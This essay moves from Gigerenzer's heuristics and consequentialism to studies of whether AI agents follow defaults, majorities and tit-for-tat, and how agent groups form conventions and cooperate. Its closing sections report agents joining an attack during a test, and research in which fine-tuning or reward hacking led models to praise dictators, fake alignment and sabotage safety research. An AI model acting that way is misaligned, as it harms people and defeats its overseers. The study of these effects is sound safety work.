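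This is a good objection to a common piece of advice, but Gigerenzer concludes too much from it. A person who uses a heuristic also leaves most of the conditions unmet, so the objection doesn't show that heuristics do better. It also doesn't discredit the best outcome as a measure. We know that competition made things worse in the example only because 0 is less than 32 on the scale that defines the optimum, and "second best" means the highest point on that scale still within reach.

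Gigerenzer concludes that maximization cannot be "a sound gold standard" for large worlds. That is plausible if he means a standard for making decisions. But if he means a standard for ranking results, his own work depends on something similar, because he had to rank their financial results to say that 1/N beat the mean-variance portfolio.

### What a consequentialist can keep

Consequentialists judge actions solely by their consequences, and most think the right action is the one with the best consequences. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gigerenzer objected in his 2008 chapter that maximizing theories like this one require too much computation, have imprecise central criteria and make it hard to establish trust between people. The philosophers Julia Driver and Don Loeb replied in the same volume and mostly criticized his treatment of consequentialism. Gigerenzer answered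 them there, and in 2010 he still argued against maximization as an ideal.

Consequentialists usually defend their view by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. Even if the best route to the airport is the fastest one, a driver who stops at every junction to calculate it may miss the plane. Similarly, someone can believe that the right action is the one with the best consequences and that people will do more good by following simple rules.

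In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Agrawal and Danks trace a clear version of this idea to the philosopher R. M. Hare. He imagined an archangel who can calculate everything and a "prole" who cannot think critically and must rely on intuition. Humans are somewhere in between, so they should use both calculation and intuition.

The distinction deals well with the objection about computation, and it also helps with trust. The philosopher W. D. Ross imagined a choice between keeping a promise to one person, which would produce 1,000 units of good, and doing something else for another person, which would produce 1,001. If people broke promises for one extra unit, nobody could rely on them, so a consequentialist has good reason to become someone who keeps promises without doing the sum. Ross himself thought promises bind us in their own right, and the distinction doesn't answer that.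 The objection about imprecision also survives, because consequentialists still have to say what they want to maximize. Gigerenzer mentions that some would maximize total happiness and others the number of happy people.

He also compares a moral theory that no mind could put into practice to "a ship without a sail". A consequentialist can reply that the criterion is meant to help people choose rules rather than to guide each action. But it can do this only if someone can tell, at least roughly and in hindsight, which rules lead to better consequences.

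Agrawal and Danks try to explain how the rules and the criterion could work together. They propose that people follow moral maxims, principles that approximate the right action in many situations, and override them in circumstances that can be precisely described. They want to avoid two familiar problems. In rule worship, someone follows a rule even though they know that breaking it would do more good. In collapse, people add so many exceptions that they are back to judging every action separately.

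Their model is chess, where players can't calculate every line to the end, so they follow principles such as "control the center". A good player will abandon the center when she sees a forced checkmate in three moves. She doesn't need a longer version of the rule that lists every exception.

The chess analogy explains how a rule can be useful without being absolute. But chess players agree on the goal, and they learn from thousands of finished games which principles help to reach it. Morality has no such agreement or record. A chess player can also verify a forced checkmate, whereas a person who thinks that breaking a promise will do a great deal of good usually can't verify that, and may be fooling himself because he would rather not keep it.

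Agrawal and Danks draw on research that treats people as making the best use of limited mental resources. Suppose one option is correct 10 percent of the time and another 90 percent. Always choosing the second would succeed 90 percent of the time, but people often choose each option in proportion to its chance of being correct, which succeeds 0.1² + 0.9² = 82 percent of the time. They would choose this way if they imagined a single outcome each time and went with it. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority would raise the success rate to about 88 percent, and no amount of further thought could raise it above 90. If thinking takes time, stopping early can be sensible, even though the resulting choices look irrational.

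This is close to the optimization under constraints that Simon objected to. Gigerenzer could object that in a large world people don't know what more thinking would gain them. That is a fair objection to the idea that people calculate when to stop. But an observer can still compare how well different stopping rules turn out, and a standard for judging rules requires only that comparison. Agrawal and Danks add that their analysis is modular, so someone could replace consequences with another criterion, such as virtue. The goal therefore has to come from outside their theory, as it does with Gigerenzer's.

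### Rules chosen for their results and rules nobody chose

Rule consequentialism is a theory about which rules people ought to have, while Gigerenzer's account describes the rules they already have, most of which they never chose. Both can be true, since a rule consequentialist may accept his description and wish people had different rules.

Rule consequentialism and ecological rationality also judge a rule in different surroundings. In the version of rule consequentialism that Agrawal and Danks describe, a rule is right if everyone's adopting it would increase utility. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where 1 percent of moves are mistakes, players would average 2.99 points a round if everyone tried to cooperate every time, compared with 2.25 if everyone played tit-for-tat. This standard therefore favors unconditional cooperation. But in an environment full of constant defectors, an unconditional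 cooperator gets 0 points a round and a tit-for-tat player gets about 1. Someone who studies ecological rationality takes the other players as they are and would prefer tit-for-tat there.

Likewise, copying the majority can serve a newcomer well if enough of her colleagues think for themselves, but it would be a poor rule for everyone to follow.

Some rule consequentialists now assume more realistic conditions. Brad Hooker asks what would happen if the overwhelming majority of people, rather than everyone, accepted a rule, and he takes into account the burden of getting them to accept it. That burden depends heavily on people's psychology. If people already tend to leave defaults alone, a government can use that tendency with little effort, whereas teaching everyone to examine every default might take years and mostly fail. So a rule consequentialist has reason to consider changing environments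 as well as rules.

### Which version survives

Gigerenzer writes that the norm for evaluating a decision is "success in the world", rather than consistency alone. This fails as a complete moral standard because it doesn't specify what the decision should achieve. If we can choose the goal after seeing what a rule achieves, we can make any rule fit perfectly.

One rule can still reach a stated goal better than another in a given environment, whether the goal is good or terrible. "Don't break ranks" may have been an excellent rule for keeping Battalion 101 together, but that is no defense of anyone in it. People have to defend the goal on other grounds, such as the interests of those affected, their rights or what they could reasonably accept.

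Facts about minds and environments still matter somewhat to that defense. If no rule that people can follow would reach a goal in any environment they could build, they have a reason to adopt a more modest goal. Research on heuristics can also make some moral disagreements unnecessary. In the hospital example, people had to weigh injuries against resignations because reporting mistakes caused bad feeling. If managers stopped punishing nurses for reported mistakes, the bad feeling might largely disappear. Reporting would then do better on both counts, and people who disagree about how to compare an injury with a resignation could still agree on the rule.

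## Do AI agents follow defaults, majorities and their partners' last move?

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, often with tools and among other agents. An agent that books a trip will come across preset options, and one that works in a group may read the other members' answers before giving its own. So Gigerenzer's questions about people also arise for agents. In one respect they are easier to test on agents, because researchers can put the same question to a model hundreds of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones.

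### What would show that an agent follows a rule?

Suppose an agent books a flight and keeps the carbon offset that the airline has preset. It may have kept the offset because it was the default, because it judged the offset worth the price, or because it always picks the first option on a page. To test whether the default matters, researchers can repeat the booking with "no offset" as the default and leave everything else the same. Suppose the agent keeps the offset in 90 of 100 bookings when it is the default. If it still adds the offset in 85 of 100 when it isn't, the default has little effect. If it adds the offset in only 10, the default has a large effect.

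Researchers can test for majority copying by keeping the question the same and changing which answer the others give. They can test for tit-for-tat by changing only the partner's last move in a match. If the agent is playing tit-for-tat, changing its own last move should make no difference.

A heuristic ignores information, so researchers should also change something that the rule ignores, such as the price of the offset, while keeping the default the same. If an agent drops the offset when the price triples, it was weighing the offer, and the default was at most one of several considerations.

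Even an agent that passes both halves may not compute the rule. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) point out that it is easier to observe how an artificial agent behaves than how it reasons, and that researchers mostly evaluate the results. A model might keep defaults because its training text contains many forms that people left unchanged, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to "if there is a default, do nothing". The difference hardly matters for predicting what the agent will do in similar situations, but it could matter a lot in an unfamiliar one.

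The main experiments use puzzles, word choices and games for points. They are relevant to moral conduct only if models make moral and nonmoral choices in the same way. Gigerenzer proposes that people do, but the evidence is limited even for people.

### Defaults that models hardly ever refuse

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that other researchers designed for people. The player sees several baskets, each with unknown numbers of different prizes, and knows how many points each kind of prize is worth. For 2 points, the player can find out how many prizes of one kind are in one basket. The player then picks a basket.

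In half of the games, the player can first accept or decline a default basket. This is always the basket with the most prizes in total, so it is the best choice if all prizes are worth the same and often a decent one if they aren't. In the other half, this basket isn't offered as a default, but the researchers can still count how often players choose it.

People chose that basket 51 percent of the time when it was unmarked and 88 percent of the time when it was the default. Under the assumptions used earlier for organ donation, about three-quarters of people, or (0.88 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), would take whichever basket was the default. The share would be 100 percent for GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which chose the default practically every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the basket 33 percent of the time when it was unmarked and 99 percent of the time when it was the default. Claude 3.5 Sonnet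 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the default about 90 percent of the time, much as people did.

Cherep and colleagues call six of the eight models hypersensitive to the default, but that sensitivity helped in this game. Picking at random earns 150 points and perfect play about 184. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually chose without uncovering anything, earned 147 points without a default and 179 with one. People earned 161 without a default and 175 with one. The default heuristic suits this environment because the researchers had picked a good default.

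In another version, the researchers suggested a randomly chosen basket at the start and uncovered its largest number. People took the suggestion 37 percent of the time, and the models took it between 62 and 99 percent of the time. Without suggestions, GPT-4o and people had both earned 171 points. With early suggestions, people earned 172 and no model earned more than 159. The models' readiness to accept what was offered probably lowered their scores here, although it had helped them in the other version.

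It isn't clear that the models were following the default heuristic in Gigerenzer's sense. Players had to accept or decline, so neither choice was doing nothing. Accepting a labeled basket looks more like following a recommendation. A rule of leaving defaults alone also can't explain the behavior of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which declined every default unless its prompt included sample games played by people, although it could still pick the same basket later.

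Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them sample games removed their sensitivity to defaults and suggestions. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so we can't infer from these rates how often an agent in late 2026 keeps a default.

### Six answers against one

Research on majorities usually starts from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which he asked people which of three lines matched a fourth after several confederates had given the same wrong answer. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) adapted the idea to test 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered alone, and then again after reading answers that the researchers had written and attributed to six other agents.

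In one condition the six agents simply gave a wrong answer. In another, they gave right answers in earlier rounds and a wrong one in the last. In a third, they gave wrong answers in earlier rounds and the right one in the last. Nobody told the model which answers were correct. The table gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly in company:

| Model | Others wrong | Others wrong after being right | Others right after being wrong |
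|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 15% | 43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15% | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen2 72B | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40% | 28% | 66% |

Weng and colleagues count all three columns as conformity, but the last one shows nearly the opposite. It covers cases where the model found the right answer alone, the six others gave the same answer, and the model still switched to a wrong one. A model that copied the majority would score zero in that column. The two Llama models seem to have rejected the group's answers because it had been wrong before, even when those answers matched their own. The small Qwen2 7B came closest to simply copying the majority, giving up 95 percent of its correct answers when the others were wrong.

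Some of these switches may have nothing to do with the group, because a model can also change its answer when someone asks it again. The size of the majority still matters. Asch found that a single dissenter greatly weakens the pressure on people to conform. Llama 3 70B also conformed much less when one of the six group members disagreed with the rest. But Qwen2 72B's conformity rate rose from about 30 to 40 percent with a dissenter, in the condition that built trust in the group.

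Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) ran a better test on current models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on ten sentences with a missing word. They first had each model fill in each blank 100 times to find out which words it favored. Then they offered it a choice between two words, along with two implausible fillers. The model chose 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that some other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. The options appeared in the same series of random orders both times, so the only difference was whether the model saw the group's answers.

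When both words were among the model's own favorites, one other participant choosing the less popular word raised its share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. The shift with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the group chose a word the model had never written itself, the shift was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favorite, 24 if it was somewhat close and zero if it was far off.

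These models pass the first half of the test and fail the second. The majority changes what they choose, but the size of the change depends on how good the majority's answer is. An agent that treats other people's answers as evidence would behave this way. Suppose a model picks a word 20 percent of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4, and each participant who chooses that word doubles the odds. Five participants raise the odds to 32 to 4, or 89 percent. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, the same five participants raise the word's share only to 0.3 percent. The same way of weighing evidence can therefore look like strong conformity on one question and complete independence on another. The real shifts don't follow this arithmetic exactly, since they hardly grew between five and ten participants.

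These two studies can't establish whether newer models are more independent. Weng and colleagues' questions had right answers, while a blank in a sentence often has several good ones, so a shift of 49 points doesn't show more conformity than a conformity rate of 24 percent. Neither study tested people on the same task. Majorities clearly still influence current models, at least when choosing between plausible answers. Larger models may be more independent. Within the Qwen2 family, the smallest model kept its correct answer both when the group had earned trust and when it had earned doubt for 20 percent of questions, compared with 58 percent for the largest.

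### One defection and no forgiveness

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that, as a grudger would. A tit-for-tat player would have retaliated once and then gone back to cooperating.

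In this version, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector earned 10 and the other player nothing. GPT-4 therefore finished with 90 points and its partner with 10. Under tit-for-tat, both would have finished with 74. GPT-4's strategy was better for itself but worse for its partner and for the two combined. It was also the textbook choice, because both players know when the last round will come.

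The researchers renamed the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and set the game in two different stories. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving in nearly every version. When they told it exactly what the partner would do, it defected from the start. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection, as people do in similar experiments. Tit-for-tat players and grudgers would both ignore that information, so GPT-4 wasn't tied to the grudger's rule, even though its choices matched that rule in one setting.

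Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. When GPT-4 had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, the two players cooperated with each other slightly more often. The experiment only tested people playing with the model, so it doesn't show how people would have treated the partner who defected once.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in the style of Axelrod's, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most tournaments began with two copies each of two models and ten classic programs, including tit-for-tat. After each of the first four phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The researchers told the models how likely the match was to end after each round, and they varied this chance between tournaments:

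| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. When the chance was lower, Gemini's cooperation collapsed, while GPT-4o mini's rose. GPT-4o mini was eliminated by the third phase of the short-match tournament, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

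Retaliation alone can't explain the collapse. When another round follows only a quarter of the time, three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. Tit-for-tat always opens by cooperating, so a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated at least 75 percent of the time. Gemini must have defected on the first move of nearly every match.

In longer matches, Payne and Alloui-Cros looked at how each model responded to the previous round. Gemini tended to punish defectors and to exploit partners who cooperated too readily. GPT-4o mini was more forgiving, and Claude 3 Haiku, which joined one tournament, was the most willing to cooperate again after a partner had exploited it. None of the three played plain tit-for-tat. Each tournament ran only once, so another run could have produced different populations and somewhat different rates.

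These models are also old by now. In the tournaments with a 90 percent chance of another round, the newer model from each company cooperated more than its predecessor, with Gemini going from 63 to 85 percent and OpenAI's model from 81 to 88. That trend may not have continued. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) is about models "across providers and generations", and if the finding in its title is right, the new models differ in how much they cooperate.

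### Why would a model behave this way?

Models learn from text in which people accept defaults, go along with their friends and return favors, so they may be imitating people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) gives this some support, since suitably calibrated models matched people's average behavior in a range of game experiments without instructions to play particular characters. But models could match that average without using the same rules as people. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why several models took the default more often than people did.

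Payne and Alloui-Cros think the models' memory of the research literature can't explain their results, because the experiments varied how long matches lasted and which opponents the models faced. But Gemini could still have learned from text the general lesson that short relationships favor defection, which any textbook on the prisoner's dilemma explains. GPT-4 presumably learned from similar books, yet Akata and colleagues found that it did not adjust its play when the chance of another round varied.

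Another possible explanation is that training has made the models agreeable. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Cherep and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the effect of defaults, but they did not test it. Agreeableness would explain why models accept almost anything a prompt offers them, but it fits badly with two other results: GPT-4 defected nine times in a row, and current models did not follow ten participants who chose a word with a quite different meaning. Perhaps the training makes a model agreeable towards its user but not towards everyone the user mentions.

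The best test would be to give one model the same defaults before and after that stage of training. Both versions should show an effect if it comes from learning from human text, but the effect should be much larger after training if it comes from agreeableness. None of these experiments made that comparison.

The third explanation is that models reason about the task. It has the best support where a change in the facts changed the choice. Gemini responded to the length of the match, GPT-4 to the possibility of a partner's mistakes, and the 2026 models to the meaning of the words. The evidence against it is that extra reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from following the cue. The default effect persisted when models were prompted to reason step by step. When Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers, Llama 3 70B gave in to a trusted group half as often, but Qwen2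 72B's rate rose from 31 to 45 percent.

A model's explanation of its own answers is also weak evidence. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain answers they had changed to conform with a group. Llama 3 70B's explanations mentioned the group's influence in 63 percent of cases, and Qwen2 72B's did so in 3 percent.

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations that models wrote before each move, and they conclude that this reasoning guided the moves, but one of their examples raises doubts. A Gemini model justified defecting by noting that the match had a 25 percent chance of ending after each round and that its partner had defected twice. But the partner was playing generous tit-for-tat, which never defects first, so it was only answering Gemini's own defections. Steady cooperation would also have scored slightly higher, given the 75 percent chance of another round and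 a partner that forgave one defection in ten. Gemini's explanation covered the right considerations, but its conclusion was poor. Researchers could test whether such explanations affect the moves by editing one before the model moves.

On balance, the models' reasoning about the task explains more of the variation than their agreeableness does, though that reasoning may consist largely of arguments they learned from human text.

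### What would someone like me do here?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose an alternative to both heuristics and calculation as explanations of human behavior. They assume that the human brain contains something that works like a language model, and that people act by completing patterns they have absorbed from their culture. In effect, a person answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

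Like Gigerenzer, they reject the idea that people maximize expected value. But they replace his toolbox of short rules with a single process that draws on everything a person has learned about roles, places and customs. On their account, if Maria keeps quiet about her colleague's expenses, she is doing what an employee like her does in an office like hers, and "copy your coworkers" is only an observer's summary of her behavior. The theory uses language models to explain people, so it is natural to apply it to AI agents too, though its purpose is to explain human norms.

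The theory is hard to test against its main competitor. Leibo and colleagues grant that incentives affect what people do, but they claim that pattern completion can explain all such effects. They regard rationality as a norm that some communities teach. On this view, Gemini defected in short matches because that is what a player who knows game theory does. GPT-4o mini cooperated in the same matches, and one could say that it was completing the pattern of a helpful assistant. Unless someone specifies the pattern beforehand, the theory can explain either result after the fact, which is also the weakness of an unfinished toolbox. Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than those that need numbers for people's preferences. They largely set tit-for-tat aside because they want to explain how people treat strangers rather than partners they know.

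The theory differs from simple rules in one prediction, that an agent's choices should depend on who it takes itself to be. Weng and colleagues replaced the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant with descriptions of an independent thinker. Llama 3 70B then kept 40 percent of its correct answers across the trust and doubt conditions, up from 29 percent, and Qwen2 72B kept 69 percent, up from 58. This fits the theory, although a model that only obeys instructions would change in the same way. GPT-4 refused to forgive under two different cover stories, which fits the theory less well. A better test would keep the payoffs and the partner's moves fixed and vary only whether the agent is described as a friend, a judge or a trader. An agent that followed tit-for-tat would play the same way in all three versions.

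## What happens to AI agents' conduct when their social environment changes?

The models that accepted nearly every basket did well when the researchers had picked a good basket to offer and badly when the researchers had picked one at random. This is a small example of mismatch between a heuristic and its environment, which AI agents may face more often than people do. A company can move an agent from internal office software to an open marketplace in an afternoon. People who change jobs learn from what goes wrong, if slowly. But an agent's training has usually ended before it starts work, so it can adjust only to what is in its instructions, its notes and its current task.

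Four changes matter most for the rules on Gigerenzer's list:

| Change | Rule it upsets | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New partners | Tit-for-tat | The agent has no last move to return, so it cooperates with a cheat who then moves on |
| Shorter relationships | Tit-for-tat | With the usual payoffs, cheating pays once the chance of another round falls below two-thirds |
| Someone with other aims sets the defaults | Default heuristic | The agent keeps the option that suits the seller |
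| Peers are copies of one model | Majority copying | Agreement may come from a single shared mistake |

People also change partners and meet sellers who preset the expensive option. They have no experience of peers who are copies of themselves.

### Nine copies of one model

Nine copies of one model that always agree are no more reliable than one copy, just as the nine nurses who all followed one person were no more reliable than that person. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, so is the majority vote of its copies. A majority of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be right 73 percent of the time.

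The eight extra answers can even do harm by making an agent that consults the copies overconfident. If the agent treated the nine answers as independent, each would multiply the odds in favor of the answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Nine matching answers would give odds of 1.5⁹, or about 38 to 1, and the agent would be 97 percent sure of an answer that is right 60 percent of the time.

Real copies of a model don't always agree, because models usually generate text partly at random, but this variety doesn't make a majority vote reliable. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on half of all questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half. A single copy is then right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of nine copies is almost always right on the easy half but right only 10 percent of the time on the hard half, which averages 55 percent. In this case, an agent would do better to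 ask one copy than to follow the majority. Using different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same text may share many mistakes.

### Conventions that form without a leader

Agents in a group can also settle on a common practice that nobody chose. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents built on the same model played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter after about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

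In a version with only two letters, Ashery and colleagues examined the early choices of Llama 3.1 70B agents. At least on the second move, the agents almost always followed a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. After a match in its first interaction, an agent kept its letter 99 percent of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97 percent of the time.

After a group had long agreed on one letter, the researchers changed its environment by adding agents that always used the other. The share of such agents needed to overturn the convention depended on the model and on which letter the group had been using. It ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 70B, which was a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent for Llama 2 70B. In similar experiments with people, about 25 percent was enough.

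One stubborn agent could convert a whole group to a new letter if the others strictly follow win-stay, lose-shift, keeping their letter after a match and switching after a mismatch. When two ordinary agents with different letters meet, they exchange letters, so the totals stay the same. When an ordinary agent with the old letter meets the stubborn one, only the ordinary agent switches. The new letter can therefore gain users but never lose them, and eventually everyone has it. Agents that weigh several past interactions are harder to convert, because one mismatch counts for little against a run of successes.

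The groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have alone. On its first move, Llama 3.1 70B chose almost evenly between the letters Q and M, picking M 51 percent of the time. By the third interaction M's share was 56 percent, and its lead grew as agents copied what had worked. Someone who tested each agent separately would have missed this group preference. The choice of letter is harmless, and agents might defend a convention about honesty or safety more firmly, but we can't tell from these experiments whether they would.

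### Cooperation among strangers

Tit-for-tat is useless if partners never meet twice. People often still cooperate in that situation by helping those known to have helped others. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) asked whether language models would develop a similar reliance on reputation. Their agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No pair met twice, but the donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that.

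Game theorists have worked out when it makes sense to help only those with a good record. If helping costs c and is worth b to the recipient, and a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q, the practice can resist people who never give as long as

qb > c

When the gift doubles in value, q must be above one-half. From the second round on, donors in this game always had some record to go on, so lack of information wasn't the obstacle.

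Each generation had 12 agents. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five groups using GPT-4o, though it had been low from the start. One Claude strategy from the first generation opened by giving 40 percent, and one from the tenth opened by giving 62 percent. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies opened by giving 20 percent in the first generation and 6 percent in the tenth.

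Small initial differences may have affected which groups succeeded. The three successful Claude groups gave away between 50 and 54 percent in the first generation, and the two unsuccessful ones gave away 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group below some threshold ends up in mutual defection, but five groups are too few to establish this. When donors could see only one past act, cooperation grew less with Claude and stopped growing with Gemini 1.5 Flash. All three models are now old, so the study is better evidence that environments and models interact than of how agents behave in late 2026.

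It also doesn't show why Claude's groups improved. Generous agents may have survived more often, or Claude may have made the advice more generous with each rewrite.

### Adaptation without learning

A newer experiment separates these explanations. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solve long multiplication problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model gets before a task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes were free, but each token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost 1. The researchers replaced agents that ran out of money with new ones whose prompts were reworded copies of a successful agent's prompt.

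Both markets started with agents that were right 37 percent of the time. After 25 rounds, accuracy was 94 percent in the market that punished mistakes and 10 percent in the market that charged for length. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and didn't know the payment rule, so the difference did not come from agents learning.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran groups in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in these groups rose from 38 to 67 percent, which was not statistically significant with ten runs. The rise may still be real, because rewording a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. If so, rewording would account for about half of the 57-point gain in the first market. It can't explain the fall to 10 percent, which was a change in the opposite direction.

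In the second market, agents that saved money by writing less also made more mistakes, because they did less of the working. Nobody wanted wrong answers, but customers who keep dropping the more expensive agents could change how agents in general behave, without any developer intending it. This is a different danger from a single agent misapplying a rule.

The study compares two constant environments without switching between them, but its payments suggest what a switch would do. An agent from the second market would lose 350 units a round in the first, since it would earn 100 and pay an average of 450 in fines. An agent from the first market, which writes 443 tokens per answer, would lose 343 a round in the second. Either agent, with 1,000 units, would be bankrupt in three rounds. Their replacements would need to come from prompts that still vary, but in eight of ten runs of the second market,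 every surviving agent descended from the same original prompt. Such a group might have little variation to select from, although the upward drift in the neutral groups suggests that it could recover.

### Which moral instructions survive?

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a band of hunter-gatherers with eight agents, mostly running on GPT-5-mini. Prompts made two of them selfish and two devoted to kin. Two others cared about anyone who cared about others in return, and the last two cared about everyone. Agents could gather, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their parent's type. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps:

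| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The kin-focused agents did best in easy conditions and died out in all eight runs with scarce food or less time to talk. That contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other differences are much less certain. Even if hiding the types made no difference to universal agents, they would come out this far ahead about one time in seven. Zhou and colleagues write that universal agents lead when it is hard to judge others, but reciprocal agents survived more often than universal agents when there was less time to talk.

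The agents acted on the dispositions they were given, so the simulation tests which instructions last in which surroundings, not which ones an agent would adopt. It still supports the idea that how well a moral disposition works depends on the environment, because a policy of caring only for one's family was the most successful in one world and the least successful in two others.

### When many agents do the same thing

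In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company during a test, according to an investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents may have followed the crowd, as people did at Józefów, but the number alone doesn't show this. Agents built on the same model and given similar tasks could each have made the same decision independently, just as nine copies of a model can give the same wrong answer without communicating.

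To distinguish copying from a shared tendency, researchers would have to vary only what the agents knew about the others, as in the tests on single agents, and see whether those who knew that others had joined were more likely to join. The distinction also matters for prevention, because keeping agents apart can stop copying but doesn't change a tendency they all share.

### A misplaced rule or a bad character?

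Several experiments have found that teaching an AI agent a bad rule in a narrow setting also causes trouble in very different settings. This is unexpected if agents act on simple rules that fit some environments and not others, because the trouble should then occur mainly in settings similar to the one where the agent learned the rule.

The best-known experiment is by Betley and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). They gave a well-behaved model further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to a broader set of 48. Betley and colleagues called it emergent misalignment. Most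 of the effect went away when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

An Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) found a similar spread from reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was for. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models which learned to do this on coding problems went on to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research. Jose and Stastny reproduced the broad effect in Llama 3.3 70B. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

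The rules "write flawed code" and "cheat on coding tests" don't cover dictators. It looks more as if the models had inferred what sort of agent they were. The security-course result supports this, since the code was the same and only its apparent purpose differed. In a similar example from Sreenivasan, a child copies an answer to help a friend and doesn't think of it as dishonest.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, traces the effect largely to features inside the models that represent a "toxic persona". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened and weakened such features in four models. They could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time and bring a misaligned one almost back to normal.

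Nadaf had a model read identical answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The pattern of differences was similar across four unrelated subjects, and it was present before the fine-tuning that produced misaligned answers. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. But blocking the speaker pattern also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so it may have prevented the model from learning from those data altogether.

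Role-play seems to differ from emergent misalignment. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model to play a character changes fairly little of what it internally treats as true, whereas emergent misalignment changes this even on topics well outside the training.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for character in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained some models on answers written in an evil manner and others on answers that were merely wrong. The evil manner spread widely, while the wrong answers led to almost no misalignment by their measure. But that measure counted only clear malice or encouragement of wrongdoing, and the evil training answers were full of malice, so we would expect the models trained on them to score higher.

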